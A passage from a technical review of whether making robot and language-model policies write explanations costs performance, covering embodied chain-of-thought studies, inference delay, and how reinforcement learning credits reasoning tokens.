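The main charts for Tec and colleagues' rule-writing system show average rewards over three seeds, with bands extending one standard error either side of the average. With three seeds, such a band covers the true average only about 58 per cent of the time. Readers may mistake it for a 95 per cent interval, which would be 4.3 times as wide. Tec and colleagues also smooth the curves over training steps, which makes them easier to read but adds no independent runs.

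If two methods have equally wide bands, their averages must differ by about 3.9 standard errors for a 95 per cent interval on the difference to exclude zero. That is nearly four times the distance from a curve to the edge of its band. If the averages are identical, the data can rule out only losses larger than about three standard errors, at a 5 per cent error rate.

With three seeds per system, an ordinary t-test therefore has 80 per cent power only if the true difference is about three times the spread between seeds. An exact two-sided test, which does not assume that scores follow a bell curve, compares all 20 ways to divide the six scores into two groups of three. Even if every run of the rule-writing system beat every PPO run, this test could not give a p-value below 0.1. The early lead over PPO may well be real, since it appeared in all three environments, but two of these involve the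 same monitoring problem with different patient data.

The finding closest to "no loss" is that removing the explanation bonus barely changed the task reward on heat warnings. The chart for this test shows the distribution of rewards over the last 1,000 of 5,000 training steps. The rewards within each run are not independent, because they come from the same policy as it learns. With three seeds in such a noisy environment, the result is compatible with a bonus that has no effect, helps a little or does appreciable harm. To support a claim of no loss, Tec and colleagues would need to decide how large a difference in hospitalizations would still be negligible, train many more pairs of policies on the same summers, and report an interval for the difference.

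## Must the text be written before the action?

The agents in "Tell me why!" did better after learning to explain, although they wrote nothing when they acted. In the locked-file study, models broke far fewer rules when they reasoned just before each command. These studies used different agents and tasks, so they can't show how much of a typical gain comes from learning to explain and how much from explaining when acting. Researchers working on robots and driving have separated these effects by training similar policies on the same text and letting only some of them use it when they act.

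Most of these policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. For a VLA that explains and then acts, the explanation cost has three parts:

C = D − G_train − G_read.

G_train is the return gained by learning to write the text, G_read is any further gain from letting the action depend on it, and D is the return lost because the robot waits for the text. Either gain could be negative. A training-only explanation keeps G_train and avoids D but gives up G_read, so it is better whenever D is larger than G_read.

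### Embodied chain of thought

In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a robot arm's policy to write notes before the arm moves. The policy restates the instruction, sets out a plan, names the current step and gives a reason for it, chooses a direction of movement, and lists the image coordinates of the gripper and other objects. For example, if the arm is holding a carrot, the policy might write that the red bowl is to the right, so the arm should move right. This reasoning is a justification, unlike the list of coordinates.

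The comparison policy, a version of OpenVLA, started from the same vision-language model and learned from the same demonstrations, but output movements directly. Over 314 trials per policy on a real arm, the notes raised the success rate from 44 to 66 per cent with the camera in a familiar position and from 30 to 64 per cent with it in a new one. Notes that covered only the steps of the task gave 48 per cent in both camera positions, so much of the gain depended on connecting those steps to the image and the robot's movements. Other AI models, including an object detector and Google's Gemini, had produced the notes used in training, so the explaining policy learned from information that OpenVLA never received.

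The notes did influence the movements. On the hardest tasks, the policy succeeded 32 per cent of the time. When a person could interrupt each attempt once, for example to point out where the screwdriver was, and ChatGPT rewrote the notes to match, success rose by 48 percentage points. But the person was supplying new information, so the gain doesn't measure G_read for notes that the policy writes by itself.

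OpenVLA generates 7 tokens per decision, whereas the explaining policy generates about 350. To save time, Zawalski and colleagues tried keeping the plan and other high-level notes for five steps before rewriting them. The policy succeeded in 72 per cent of 25 trials, compared with 63 per cent when it rewrote everything at every step. Twenty-five trials are too few to show that older notes are better, but the result was an early hint that the text might not need to be rewritten before every action.

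### Three possible reasons for the gain

*Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) tests three explanations of why the notes help. Learning to predict them might improve the model's internal representation of the scene. The notes might serve as a curriculum, so that the model learns easy connections, such as from "move left" to a motor command, before harder ones. Or the extra tokens might give the model more computation.

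The researchers designed training methods to isolate these effects. They gave the name ECoT-Lite to the methods that work without written notes. They tested the methods on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer, and on two harder versions with rearranged objects and added distractions.

| What the model learns from | What it writes in use | Success, standard tasks | Average of three versions |
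|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | Nothing | 82.0% | 67.4% |
| Notes followed by actions | Notes | 90.8% | 76.6% |
| The same, with the notes sometimes left out | Nothing | 89.4% | 76.4% |
| Notes first, actions in a later phase | Nothing | 87.1% | 72.8% |
| Notes and actions in separate examples, mixed together | Nothing | 84.2% | 69.3% |
| Actions, with notes as input that it need not predict | Nothing | 84.1% | 70.3% |
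| Actions, after 100 to 300 empty tokens | Empty tokens | 79–80% | 63–64% |

Reasoning dropout, which leaves the notes out of some training examples, produced a policy that did almost as well without writing as the policy that wrote every time. Averaged over the three versions, G_train was 9.0 points and G_read was 0.2. Pre-training on the notes before learning the actions gained 5.4 points. Mixing the two kinds of example gained only 1.9, perhaps because the model learned the two jobs with largely separate weights. Giving the model notes only as input gained 2.9 points, which weakly supports the curriculum idea.

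Empty tokens lowered success by an average of 3.8 points, and Chen and colleagues conclude that a lack of computation was not holding the model back. But empty tokens, like the dots in the locked-file study, carry no results forward. The test therefore suggests only that extra tokens alone don't help a model with about a billion parameters, and it isn't evidence against writing out intermediate steps.

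Each average is taken over 13,500 episodes and has a standard error of about 0.4 points, which does not include variation between training runs. That variation is unlikely to explain a 9-point gain, but it could easily hide a G_read of one or two points in either direction.

Writing mattered more on a real robot arm with more varied tasks. The policy that wrote full notes succeeded in 77.5 per cent of about 111 trials. Pre-training on notes gave 69.4 per cent, reasoning dropout gave 60.4 per cent, and training on actions alone gave 50.5 per cent. The dropout policy was 17 points behind the one that wrote, with a 95 per cent interval of about 5 to 29. The pre-trained policy was 8 points behind, with an interval of −4 to 20, so it may succeed as often without writing notes.

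Chen and colleagues suspect that LIBERO-90 has so few tasks that a model can memorize what its notes would contain. On the real arm, the dropout policy tended to pick up the wrong object or bump into things when it didn't write. Notes about each object's position and the next movement could plausibly have prevented those mistakes.

### One change to the attention mask

*TacitVLA* (Lu, You and colleagues, 2026) made a closer comparison. Its models have two networks. A vision-language backbone processes the images and instruction and can write text. An action expert uses the backbone's internal results to produce a chunk, a short series of movements.

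The Explicit Reasoning policy learns π(a | c, r), where c is the context, r is the reasoning text and a is the action chunk. TacitVLA learns π(a | c). Both learn to predict the same text from the same sequences with the same loss. They differ in one entry of the attention mask, which sets the parts of a sequence that each position can use. In TacitVLA, that entry stops the action expert from using the current text. A third policy, No Reasoning, has the same architecture but learns no reasoning text.

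TacitVLA's lead over No Reasoning therefore estimates G_train, and Explicit Reasoning's lead over TacitVLA estimates G_read. At inference, Explicit Reasoning generates its text from c alone, which gives the action expert more computation but no new information.

The researchers tested the policies on four benchmarks, including driving, where a typical text gives a slower truck ahead as the reason for changing lanes. These are the average scores, with standard deviations over repeated evaluations:

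| Test | No Reasoning | TacitVLA | Explicit Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMME, counting tasks only | 79.0 ± 1.0 | 89.5 ± 1.3 | 86.7 ± 2.0 |
| RoboMME, all 16 tasks | 46.5 ± 0.9 | 48.1 ± 1.0 | 45.8 ± 1.5 |
| RMBench, four tasks | 60.4 ± 1.5 | 77.5 ± 1.1 | 77.0 ± 1.9 |
| LIBERO, standard | 98.5 ± 0.3 | 98.6 ± 0.3 | 98.1 ± 0.4 |
| LIBERO-Plus, altered scenes | 67.6 ± 0.4 | 72.9 ± 0.3 | 73.5 ± 0.3 |
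| Simulated driving, scene score | 46.4 ± 2.2 | 52.5 ± 0.3 | 52.3 ± 1.4 |

In RoboMME and RMBench, which test memory, the text also serves as a record of what the robot has done. In one RMBench task, the robot must press buttons a given number of times, but the current image doesn't show how many presses it has made. The two reasoning policies add each step to a written ledger that stays in the context. TacitVLA writes its entry while the robot is carrying out the current chunk, so the entry is first available for the next chunk.

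On this task, which requires the robot to keep count, TacitVLA succeeded 74.3 per cent of the time and Explicit Reasoning 73.3 per cent, compared with 7.7 per cent for No Reasoning. The three policies were within about a point of one another on the other three RMBench tasks, so this task accounts for nearly all of the 17-point average gain. The text had to be written before later actions, but not before the action it accompanied. No Reasoning lacked both the ledger and the training on text, so the gap reflects the combined effect of both.

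#### Does "matches" rest on a test?

Lu and colleagues conclude that TacitVLA matches Explicit Reasoning on all four benchmarks because the averages are close, but they did not test for equivalence or set a margin for an acceptable loss. They trained each policy only once in each setting, so the standard deviations do not include variation between training runs.

Suppose that success varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. Two equally good policies, each trained once, would then differ by up to about 5.5 points in 95% of comparisons (1.96 × 2 × √2 ≈ 5.5). The 0.6-point difference on LIBERO-Plus would be compatible with a sizeable advantage for either policy. TacitVLA's 5.3-point lead over No Reasoning would also fall just within the range expected by chance, so the problem affects G_train as well as G_read.

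One RoboMME result suggests that such variation may be large. On the four tasks in its "reference" group, where no policy learns or writes any text, TacitVLA scored 37.8 per cent and Explicit Reasoning 27.7. Text written during these tasks can't have caused that gap. It may come from chance in training, side effects of learning the counting tasks, or different training settings.

The closest evidence to repeated training comes from runs that varied the weight on the backbone's predictions, including the text. Lu and colleagues tried three weights in each of two training set-ups on RoboMME, giving six pairs of policies. TacitVLA was 1.2 points behind in one pair and 0.5 to 9.5 points ahead in the others, with an average lead of 3.3 points across all six. If the pairs were independent repeats, the 90 per cent interval for the loss from ignoring the text would be −6.4 to −0.2 points, where negative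 values favour TacitVLA. That would support a claim of no loss on this benchmark. The calculation is rough because the pairs used different settings and shared test tasks, but it is better evidence than the repeated evaluations.

The averages also hide differences that run in opposite directions. LIBERO-Plus alters the scenes in seven ways, and two of them gave these results:

| Alteration | No Reasoning | TacitVLA | Explicit Reasoning |
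|---|---|---|---|
| Camera moved | 41.0% | 42.2% | 51.5% |
| Noise added to images | 51.7% | 60.0% | 51.1% |

When the camera had moved, letting the action depend on the text (G_read) gained about 9 points, while training on the text (G_train) gained only 1. With noisy images, training on the text gained 8 points, but letting the action depend on it lost 9. Each row covers about 1,600 cases, so the choice of cases can't explain gaps this large, though new training runs might change them.

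In driving, Explicit Reasoning travelled 1.01 km between infractions (at-fault collisions or departures from the road), while TacitVLA and No Reasoning both travelled 0.87 km. TacitVLA matched Explicit Reasoning on the overall scene score, but measured by distance between infractions, it was no safer than No Reasoning, which had never learned from text.

### Noisy notes and hidden reasoning

Text written before the action can also hurt performance if it is wrong. In *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled machine-written notes for 978,743 robot trajectories and pre-trained an explain-then-act model on increasing amounts of them. Pre-training on one collection of data raised most scores slightly, but pre-training on four lowered every score by 1.6 to 3.6 points compared with no pre-training. The researchers blame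 errors in the notes, which the model learns to reproduce and then acts on.

The paper's own model, ERVLA, learns from the notes but acts without them, and it improved as the data grew. It scored 86.9 per cent on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 70.8 per cent for a version that never learned from notes. ERVLA also generates its movements differently from the explain-then-act model that got worse, so comparing the two doesn't give a clean estimate of G_read. Learning from notes wasn't enough by itself, since a version that kept them but lacked an extra action-prediction branch scored only 61.9 per cent.

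Sun and colleagues also trained explain-then-act models on each kind of note separately. With no notes, the success rate was 19.0 per cent. Descriptions of the next movement added 4.1 points, and a predicted path through the image added 4.8. Statements of the goal, the plan, the current step or the reasons each lowered success by about a point, which may just be noise. Adding reasons to the movement descriptions increased their gain from 4.1 to 5.2 points, and all the notes together added 8.2 points to the success rate without notes. Much of the benefit of embodied chain of thought may therefore come from describing what to do rather than explaining why.

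A policy can learn from written explanations without learning to write them. In *Reasoning Without Inference Cost*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini explain each phase of a bottle-handling task, such as gripping or rotating. They then trained a policy so that its internal representation of each movement resembled a numerical encoding of the relevant explanation. After further training in a simulator, the policy succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts, compared with 79 for a policy trained on the same human demonstrations without explanations.

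Learning to predict the explanation's words gave 74 successes, and supplying the explanation as input gave 71. The 11-point gain has a 95 per cent interval of about 1 to 21, while the 5-point loss from predicting words could easily be due to chance. G_train evidently depends on both what the text contains and how the policy learns from it.

#### Latent reasoning

Latent reasoning replaces the words in the intermediate steps with lists of numbers inside the network. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (Bai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) first trained a model on written notes and predictions of what the camera would show next, then gradually replaced the notes with latent steps, and finally trained an action network to use them. In one set of simulated tasks, the model succeeded 55.2 per cent of the time without reasoning, 58.3 per cent with written text, 64.6 per cent with latent text, and 68.8 per cent with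 latent text and latent predictions of future images.

Each condition had only 96 attempts, so these rates correspond to 53, 56, 62 and 66 successes. The 95 per cent interval for the gain from written to latent text runs from about −7 to 20 points. Even the difference between no reasoning and the full latent system is of borderline statistical significance. The difference in speed is much clearer. The latent model took 135 milliseconds (ms) to respond, compared with 4,434 ms for an embodied chain-of-thought model, though that model was also larger. But a person can't read the latent steps, so a designer who needs a justification would have to produce it some other way.

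### Time as part of the cost

Chen and colleagues report that a policy with full reasoning made 1 to 1.2 decisions per second, compared with 3 to 4 for policies that write nothing. But the reasoning policy ran optimized code on an H100, a powerful data-centre processor, while the others ran ordinary code on an RTX 4090, a consumer card. With ordinary code on the 4090, the reasoning policy made only 0.3 to 0.5 decisions per second. Full reasoning was therefore 6 to 13 times slower with ordinary code on the same card, and about three times slower when it had optimized code and the H100. The optimization does little for policies that don't write.

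The delay also depends on when the text is written. Let T_action be the time needed to compute a chunk of movements, T_text the time to write the text, and T_exec the time the robot takes to carry out the chunk. Writing first gives a delay of

T_action + T_text.

If the model writes while the robot is moving, the delay is

T_action + max(0, T_text − T_exec),

because the next decision has to wait only if the writing outlasts the movement. Timings from Lu and colleagues on one H100 give these results, in milliseconds:

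| Test | T_action | T_text | T_exec | Delay if text comes first | Delay if text comes during movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMME counting | 127 | 93 | 800 | 220 | 127 |
| LIBERO | 147 | 345 | 250 | 495 | 242 |
| Driving | 127 | 143 | 100 | 269 | 170 |

The last column shows what the delay would be with a text for every chunk. For LIBERO, that is 147 + (345 − 250) = 242 ms. (Whether text that the action doesn't depend on can be a reason for it is a separate question.) TacitVLA wrote nothing in the LIBERO and driving tests, so its actual delays were 147 and 127 ms. The driving simulator requires a new decision every 100 ms, so even without text TacitVLA would be slightly too slow to keep up in real time.

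#### When waiting lowers success

In standard LIBERO tasks, nothing moves unless the robot moves it, so Explicit Reasoning's half-second delay doesn't lower its success rates. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of delay by making the objects in four LIBERO tasks move and adding artificial delays to trained policies. The policies kept the same weights and wrote no extra text, so any change in performance came from the delay.

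In one task, the robot had to set a bowl on a plate moving at 10 cm per second. A delay of 100 ms cut the success rate of π0.5, a widely used VLA, from 71.5 to 40.5 per cent. With 200 attempts in each condition, the 95 per cent interval for the drop is about 22 to 40 points. When the robot had to grasp a moving bowl, success fell from 86.5 to 74.0 per cent. When the objects were almost stationary, a 200 ms delay changed success by only a few points.

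Wen and colleagues identify two causes. First, the policy acts on an outdated image. The plate moves 2 cm in 200 ms, and the task tolerates an error of only about 3 cm. Second, the robot stops while it waits, so it has trouble keeping up with its target.

The robot can avoid the stops by carrying out movements from the previous chunk during the computation. With a 200 ms delay, this raised π0.5's success rate at dropping an object into a moving basket from 48.5 to 81.5 per cent. Another VLA, GR00T N1.7, improved only from 30 to 32 per cent.

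If computing a chunk of n movements takes m steps, the first m movements are out of date by the time the chunk is ready. The rest must keep the robot moving for the m steps it takes to compute the next chunk, so n must be at least 2m. *DynamicVLA* (2026) describes a policy for handling moving objects with n = 20 and a normal delay of about 6 steps. Its success rate held steady until the researchers had added about 4 more steps, bringing the delay to the formula's limit of 10, and then fell.

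Some tasks tolerate much longer delays. *vla.cpp* (2026) reports that the two-armed ALOHA robot still succeeded at one task in 9 or 10 of every 10 attempts with up to two seconds of added delay. Ten attempts are too few to rule out a moderate drop in success, since 9 successes are compatible with a true rate from about 60 to 98 per cent.

In the LIBERO tests, writing the text took about 345 ms, long enough for a plate moving at 10 cm per second to travel about 3.5 cm. Letting the action depend on that text raised the LIBERO-Plus score by 0.6 points overall, far less than π0.5 lost from a 100 ms delay in either the plate or the grasping task. If a VLA like TacitVLA were similarly sensitive to delay, it would do better when objects are moving by learning from the text and acting without waiting for it. The text added about 9 points when the camera position was unfamiliar, so waiting for it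 might still help there if the scene were slower.

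## Does writing reasons weaken reinforcement learning?

Most of the robot policies learned from demonstrations, which supply a target for every word and movement. Reinforcement learning supplies only a reward for what the policy did. If a policy writes 40 words of reasons before it issues a heat warning, the training algorithm has to divide the credit for the warning among those words. Most algorithms give every word the same credit, and several research groups suspect that this slows learning or makes it less reliable.

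### One reward for every word

A language model writes a text y one token at a time, so the log-probability of the whole text in state s is a sum over its tokens:

log p(y | s) = Σ_t log p(y_t | s, earlier tokens).

A policy-gradient algorithm such as PPO samples a text, carries out the action it names, and moves the weights roughly in the direction

A × ∇ log p(y | s).

Here ∇ log p(y | s) is the score, the direction in which to move the weights to make this text more likely. A is the advantage, which is how much better the result was than expected. GRPO, a popular variant, computes the advantage by sampling several attempts at the same task, subtracting their average return from each return, and dividing by the standard deviation of the returns. If two of four attempts succeed with a return of 1 and two fail with a return of 0, each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure has an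 advantage of −1.

The log-probability is a sum over tokens, so the same A multiplies every token's contribution. After a successful warning, the algorithm makes every word in the text more likely, including "alert" and any irrelevant remark. An irrelevant remark appears about as often in failed attempts as in successful ones, so the increases and decreases in its probability cancel over many attempts, but only roughly in a batch of a few hundred.

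The action is usually a small part of the text a model writes. In three puzzle games and the WebShop shopping task, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, found that actions made up between 2.6 and 15.3 per cent of the models' tokens. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, use the usual training method, which applies a single advantage to both the reasoning and the action.

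### RLiD's identity

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLiD*, worked out how much of such an update concerns the decision and how much concerns its wording. Suppose a program extracts the action a = g(y) from the text, and the environment responds only to a. The probability of an action, π(a | s), is then the total probability of all the texts that contain it, and the probability of any one text is

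p(y | s) = π(a | s) × p(y | s, a).

Taking logarithms and then gradients gives

∇ log p(y | s) = ∇ log π(a | s) + ∇ log p(y | s, a).

The first term on the right is the decision part of the score and the second is the wording part. For a fixed action, the probabilities p(y | s, a) always sum to 1, whatever the weights are, so the average of the wording part is

Σ_y p(y | s, a) × ∇ log p(y | s, a) = Σ_y ∇ p(y | s, a) = ∇ 1 = 0.

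If the advantage doesn't depend on the wording once the state and action are fixed, multiplying by A leaves this average at zero. Crediting the whole text therefore gives the same expected update as crediting only the decision, but with extra variance of

E[A² × ‖∇ log p(y | s, a)‖²].

The identity therefore implies that learning is noisier, but not that it moves in the wrong direction. The decision part still strengthens reasons that tend to produce good actions, because it equals the average score of all the texts that lead to action a. Only the differences between texts that lead to the same action average out.

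Eisenach, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Marginal Policy Gradients*, had proved a similar result for policies that choose a direction. Their policy sampled a vector, but only its direction affected the environment. Basing the updates on the direction alone roughly halved their variance in the paper's tests, and the agents learned faster.

#### What the identity assumes

The advantage must depend on the text only through the action. This condition holds in the training program of Chen, Zhang and colleagues because later prompts contain past actions and observations but not past reasons. It fails for an agent that keeps its notes, such as ReAct or a robot with a written ledger, because a note can then affect later rewards. It also fails if designers reward good explanations directly. Unreadable outputs are not a problem, because "invalid" can count as one more outcome.

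Both sides of the identity describe the same text-writing policy. That policy can't normally use the less noisy update, because doing so would require summing over every text it might have written. Chen, Zhang and colleagues train a different kind of policy, which they call a large decision model. It is given a menu of labelled actions and assigns a probability to each label in a single pass, without writing anything. This policy has no wording noise, but it also lacks the extra computation that writing provides. The identity doesn't show which of the two policies will earn more reward.

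### Coin-flip wording

A toy version of the heat-warning policy shows how quickly wording can dominate. The policy issues an alert with probability ½ and makes n choices between two equally likely wordings, such as "hot" and "sweltering". Every choice has its own weight θ, and the probability of the first option is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), with θ = 0.

The derivative of the log-probability of the chosen option is then +½ or −½, and its square is ¼. The score's second moment, meaning its average squared length, is ¼ from the decision plus n/4 from the wording. The wording share is

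(n/4) / ((n + 1)/4) = n/(n + 1).

That is 50 per cent for one wording choice, 90 per cent for nine and 97 per cent for thirty.

Now suppose an alert has an advantage of +1 and no alert has −1. The decision's weight moves by ½ towards issuing alerts on every sample, whichever action the policy tried. Each wording weight also moves by ½, but in a random direction. These random moves don't affect the return here, because every choice has its own weight. In a language model the same weights produce both words and actions, so noise from the words can disturb the actions.

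Wording can also slow learning if the algorithm caps the size of the whole update. With n = 30, capping a single sample's update at ½ shrinks the decision's step to 1/√31 of its normal size, about 18 per cent. Averaging many samples before applying the cap reduces this effect because the wording steps, unlike the decision steps, partly cancel.

### The wording share in language models

Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured the wording share in FrozenLake, a game about crossing a slippery 4×4 grid, using the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B before any reinforcement learning. For each of 24 positions, they sampled 48 outputs and compared the variation in scores among outputs with the same outcome with the variation across all outputs. Wording accounted for 71 per cent of the score's second moment when the model gave only an answer and 97 per cent when it also wrote a 30-word rationale. A repeat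 with twice as many outputs per position gave 69 and 98 per cent.

In the toy model, 71 and 97 per cent correspond to about 2.4 and 32 coin-flip choices. Even answer-only outputs can differ in wording, because the model can introduce the answer in different ways. The rationale figure needs more caution, because 84.6 per cent of the rationale outputs contained no readable action, so much of the variation was between failed outputs.

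The effect of training on wording's share of the score's second moment differed by task. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the share was still 96 per cent after training, even though the policy with rationales almost always gave a readable action. In Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, training reduced the share from 82 to 54 per cent. When the researchers counted only readable outputs and weighted them by how much the choice of action mattered, the shares after training were 94 per cent in Sokoban and 9 per cent in Countdown. The answer-only policies ended with almost no wording noise on either task.

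#### Does removing the noise help?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues built a policy whose possible texts they could list in full. It chose a very short rationale and then an action, so they could train it either on the score of the whole text or on that of the decision part alone. Training on the decision part alone gave a more accurate gradient in all six settings, but did not detectably improve return after one step. In longer training runs, some with unreadable outputs, it increased the area under the learning curve by about 7 per cent, a statistically clear difference.

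A pre-registered replication did not confirm this gain. It used three-token rationales, 20 updates and eight new seeds, and its criterion for success was an area at least 10 per cent larger. The area was 1.3 per cent larger, with a 95 per cent interval of about −4 to +7 per cent. This rules out a 10 per cent gain in that set-up, but not a smaller one. The researchers conclude that their larger gains on full tasks should not be attributed to wording noise.

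One reason may be that other noise matters more. On FrozenLake, they compared the exact advantage of every action with GRPO's estimate for a policy that writes no text. The estimates had the right sign for only 52 per cent of the decisions that made an appreciable difference. About 46 per cent of all decisions received no credit because the attempts in their group had all succeeded or all failed. When the credit for a decision is so often wrong or missing, identifying exactly which words expressed that decision helps little.

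### Separating the reasons from the menu

On Countdown, the menu policy solved 44.4 per cent of problems, and a policy that wrote a rationale before a free-text answer solved 30.7 per cent. The menu policy wrote no reasons, but it also had a label regulariser, so the gap does not isolate the effect of writing reasons. Language models often prefer some labels, such as A, regardless of the options' content, and reinforcement learning can strengthen this preference until the policy always picks the same label. The regulariser penalises uneven use of the labels while training shuffles the menu.

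Chen, Zhang and colleagues also trained an answer-only policy that writes its answer as text, and a hybrid that writes a rationale and then chooses from the menu with the regulariser. These allow a comparison with and without reasons for each kind of answer. Scores are success rates, with standard deviations over seeds where the paper gives them, and the last column shows how many times longer training took with reasons:

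| Task and form of answer | Without reasons | With reasons | Explanation cost | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, free text | 32.0 ± 2.2 | 30.7 ± 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.4× |
| Countdown, regularised menu | 44.4 ± 5.2 | 44.2 ± 5.5 | 0.2 | 2.2× |
| Sokoban, free text | 16.3 ± 8.4 | 5.9 | 10.4 | 1.9× |
| Sokoban, regularised menu | 44.5 ± 2.7 | 14.5 ± 1.1 | 30.0 | 2.6× |
| FrozenLake, regularised menu | 18.5 ± 2.9 | 14.6 ± 1.0 | 3.9 | 5.5× |

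#### Countdown

The Countdown comparison is the most careful. A policy must combine three or four numbers to reach a target, choosing from a menu that shows the result of each possible step. The researchers fixed the protocol in advance, tuned the learning rate separately for each kind of policy, and trained eight seeds of each on 25,600 episodes with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Switching from free text to the regularised menu raised the success rate by 12 to 14 points, while removing the reasons raised it by about one point or less. Most of the menu's advantage came from the regulariser. Without it, the menu policy solved 33.1 per cent of problems over seven seeds. This was not significantly different from the answer-only policy's 32.0 per cent.

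Pairing the eight seeds gives a 90 per cent interval for the performance loss from writing explanations of −0.5 to 3.1 points with free text and −4.4 to 4.9 with the menu. Both intervals include a 2-point loss, so they don't show that there is no loss, but a loss as large as the original 14-point gap is very unlikely.

These figures compare the policies after the same number of episodes. When each policy had a graphics processor to itself, the menu policy took 25.6 seconds per training iteration and the hybrid took 56.4. A run of the menu policy with four times as many episodes reached 57.9 per cent, so the policy was still improving when the main comparison stopped. If both policies had trained for the same amount of time, the comparison would therefore probably have shown a clear loss of performance from writing explanations.

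In a comparison of one trained menu policy and one hybrid, writing reasons seems to have changed which problems the policy solved but not how many. Of 256 new problems, the menu policy solved 108 and the hybrid solved 107, with only 84 in common. The two policies were equally likely to choose a step that left the target reachable. The hybrid wrote an average of 61 tokens before bad choices and 35 before good ones.

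#### Sokoban and FrozenLake

The performance losses were much larger in Sokoban, but the training recipe may explain some of them. Early in training, 86 per cent of Qwen2.5-0.5B's outputs with a free-text rationale contained no readable action. The model learned the format within 50 iterations, but its success rate stayed near 6 per cent. A menu policy trained without the regulariser also ended at 5.9 per cent after settling on a single label, so the rationale policy may have developed a similar habit. The answer-only runs varied too much for the 10-point gap to be reliable.

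The 30-point gap with the regularised menu is more than ten times the spread between the menu policy's three seeds, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But the hybrid's training did not properly credit the decision to stop writing. In some runs its rationales shrank to one token, and in others they grew to the 64-token limit. Preventing the model from ending its text early lowered the success rate to 11.4 per cent, so that change alone did not close the gap. The Countdown experiment used a larger model and credited every stopping decision, and either difference might help explain why the hybrid did so much better there.

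The FrozenLake comparison also used the smaller model. The menu policy beat the hybrid with all three seeds, by 1.6 to 8.4 points. Training was short and both success rates were low, so the gap might narrow or widen with longer training.

### When reasons help the policy learn

On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, a policy that wrote a short rationale was less accurate than the menu policy with one model and more accurate with another. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the menu policy answered 78.6 per cent correctly and the rationale policy 75.9 per cent, with three seeds each. With Qwen3.5-2B, the menu policy scored 84.0 per cent over three seeds and the rationale policy 85.8 per cent over two. If the spread between seeds is the same for both policies, the 95 per cent intervals for the effect of adding a rationale are a loss of about 1.3 to 4.1 points for the first model and a gain of about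 0.3 to 3.3 points for the second.

Qwen3.5-2B already did better with a rationale than without one before this training, so reinforcement learning had useful reasoning to build on. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rationale, because the two kinds of policy used different training software and the menu policies trained on more than twice as many episodes. Despite training on fewer episodes, the rationale policies took at least four times as much processor time.

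Reasons made a much larger difference in an earlier experiment. Zhai, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to act from images, with and without written thoughts:

| Task | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Move a number to a target | 89.4% | 26.9% |
| Make 12 from two cards | 50.0% | 29.9% |
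| Make 24 from four cards | 2.3% | 0% |
| Blackjack | 40.2% | 40.4% |
| ALFWorld household tasks | 21.7% | 16.3% |

These are the best scores reached during training, which makes noisy runs look better than they are, but the largest gaps are probably too large to be explained by this. In the number task, the model only has to choose plus or minus until the current number matches the target. A conventional image network that wrote nothing learned to do this 87.1 per cent of the time. The task therefore doesn't require written reasons, but this language model learned it much better with them.

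Writing reasons can also help a policy try more actions. Schmied and colleagues gave language models, before training them, 50 presses on a set of ten buttons with unknown average rewards. The models tried about 25 per cent of the buttons without written reasoning. With it, the smallest model tried 40 per cent and the larger two tried 65 per cent. A policy can't learn that an action is good without trying it, so this benefit could outweigh some extra noise in the updates.

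In other comparisons, the effect of writing reasons also depends on the task. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) trained models to answer questions about what people know and believe. Reinforcement learning improved the models both with and without written thoughts, but more with them. By contrast, *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (2026) cites evidence that training without written thoughts can work better for classifying images, especially with small models.

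An answer-only policy may also start to reason during training. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics with their thinking mode switched off. Their answers became longer and more like their thinking-mode answers. In the largest model, training moved the internal activations 56 per cent as far in that direction as switching the mode on would have. Researchers may therefore underestimate the effect of reasoning if they let an answer-only policy write freely. A single-pass menu policy can't change in this way because it has no room to write.

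### Giving reasons and actions different credit

Researchers can keep the reasons but give them less weight in the update. If e is the text written before action a, this means replacing the score with

α × ∇ log q(e | s) + ∇ log π(a | s, e),

where q(e | s) is again the probability of writing e, and α is between 0 and 1. An α of 1 gives the usual update.

This does more than remove wording noise, because it also changes the expected update whenever the reasons affect the action. Suppose one text always leads to an alert and another never does. Once the model has written either text, the action is certain, so the second term is zero. The policy can then learn only by making the better text more likely, so with α = 0 it learns nothing.

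Zhai and colleagues found that their model was close to this extreme. In the card and number tasks, the average log-probability of the action given the thoughts was 0.0 to one decimal place, so the thoughts almost completely determined the model's actions. In the number task, training worked when the weight on the thoughts was between 0.3 and 0.5, and failed when it was 0.1 or below or 0.7 or above. *GTR* (2025) uses the same kind of weighting.

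He and colleagues tested a related method, ActFocus, which gives less weight to reasoning tokens and more to action tokens that a fixed copy of the model is uncertain about. With PPO, it beat weighting all tokens equally in all eight combinations of task and model size. In WebShop, the larger model's rate of buying a fully suitable product rose from 22.7 to 36.7 per cent. Reducing the weight on reasoning alone raised it to 29.7 per cent, about half of the gain. The main results don't include the spread between seeds, so the smaller gains are uncertain.

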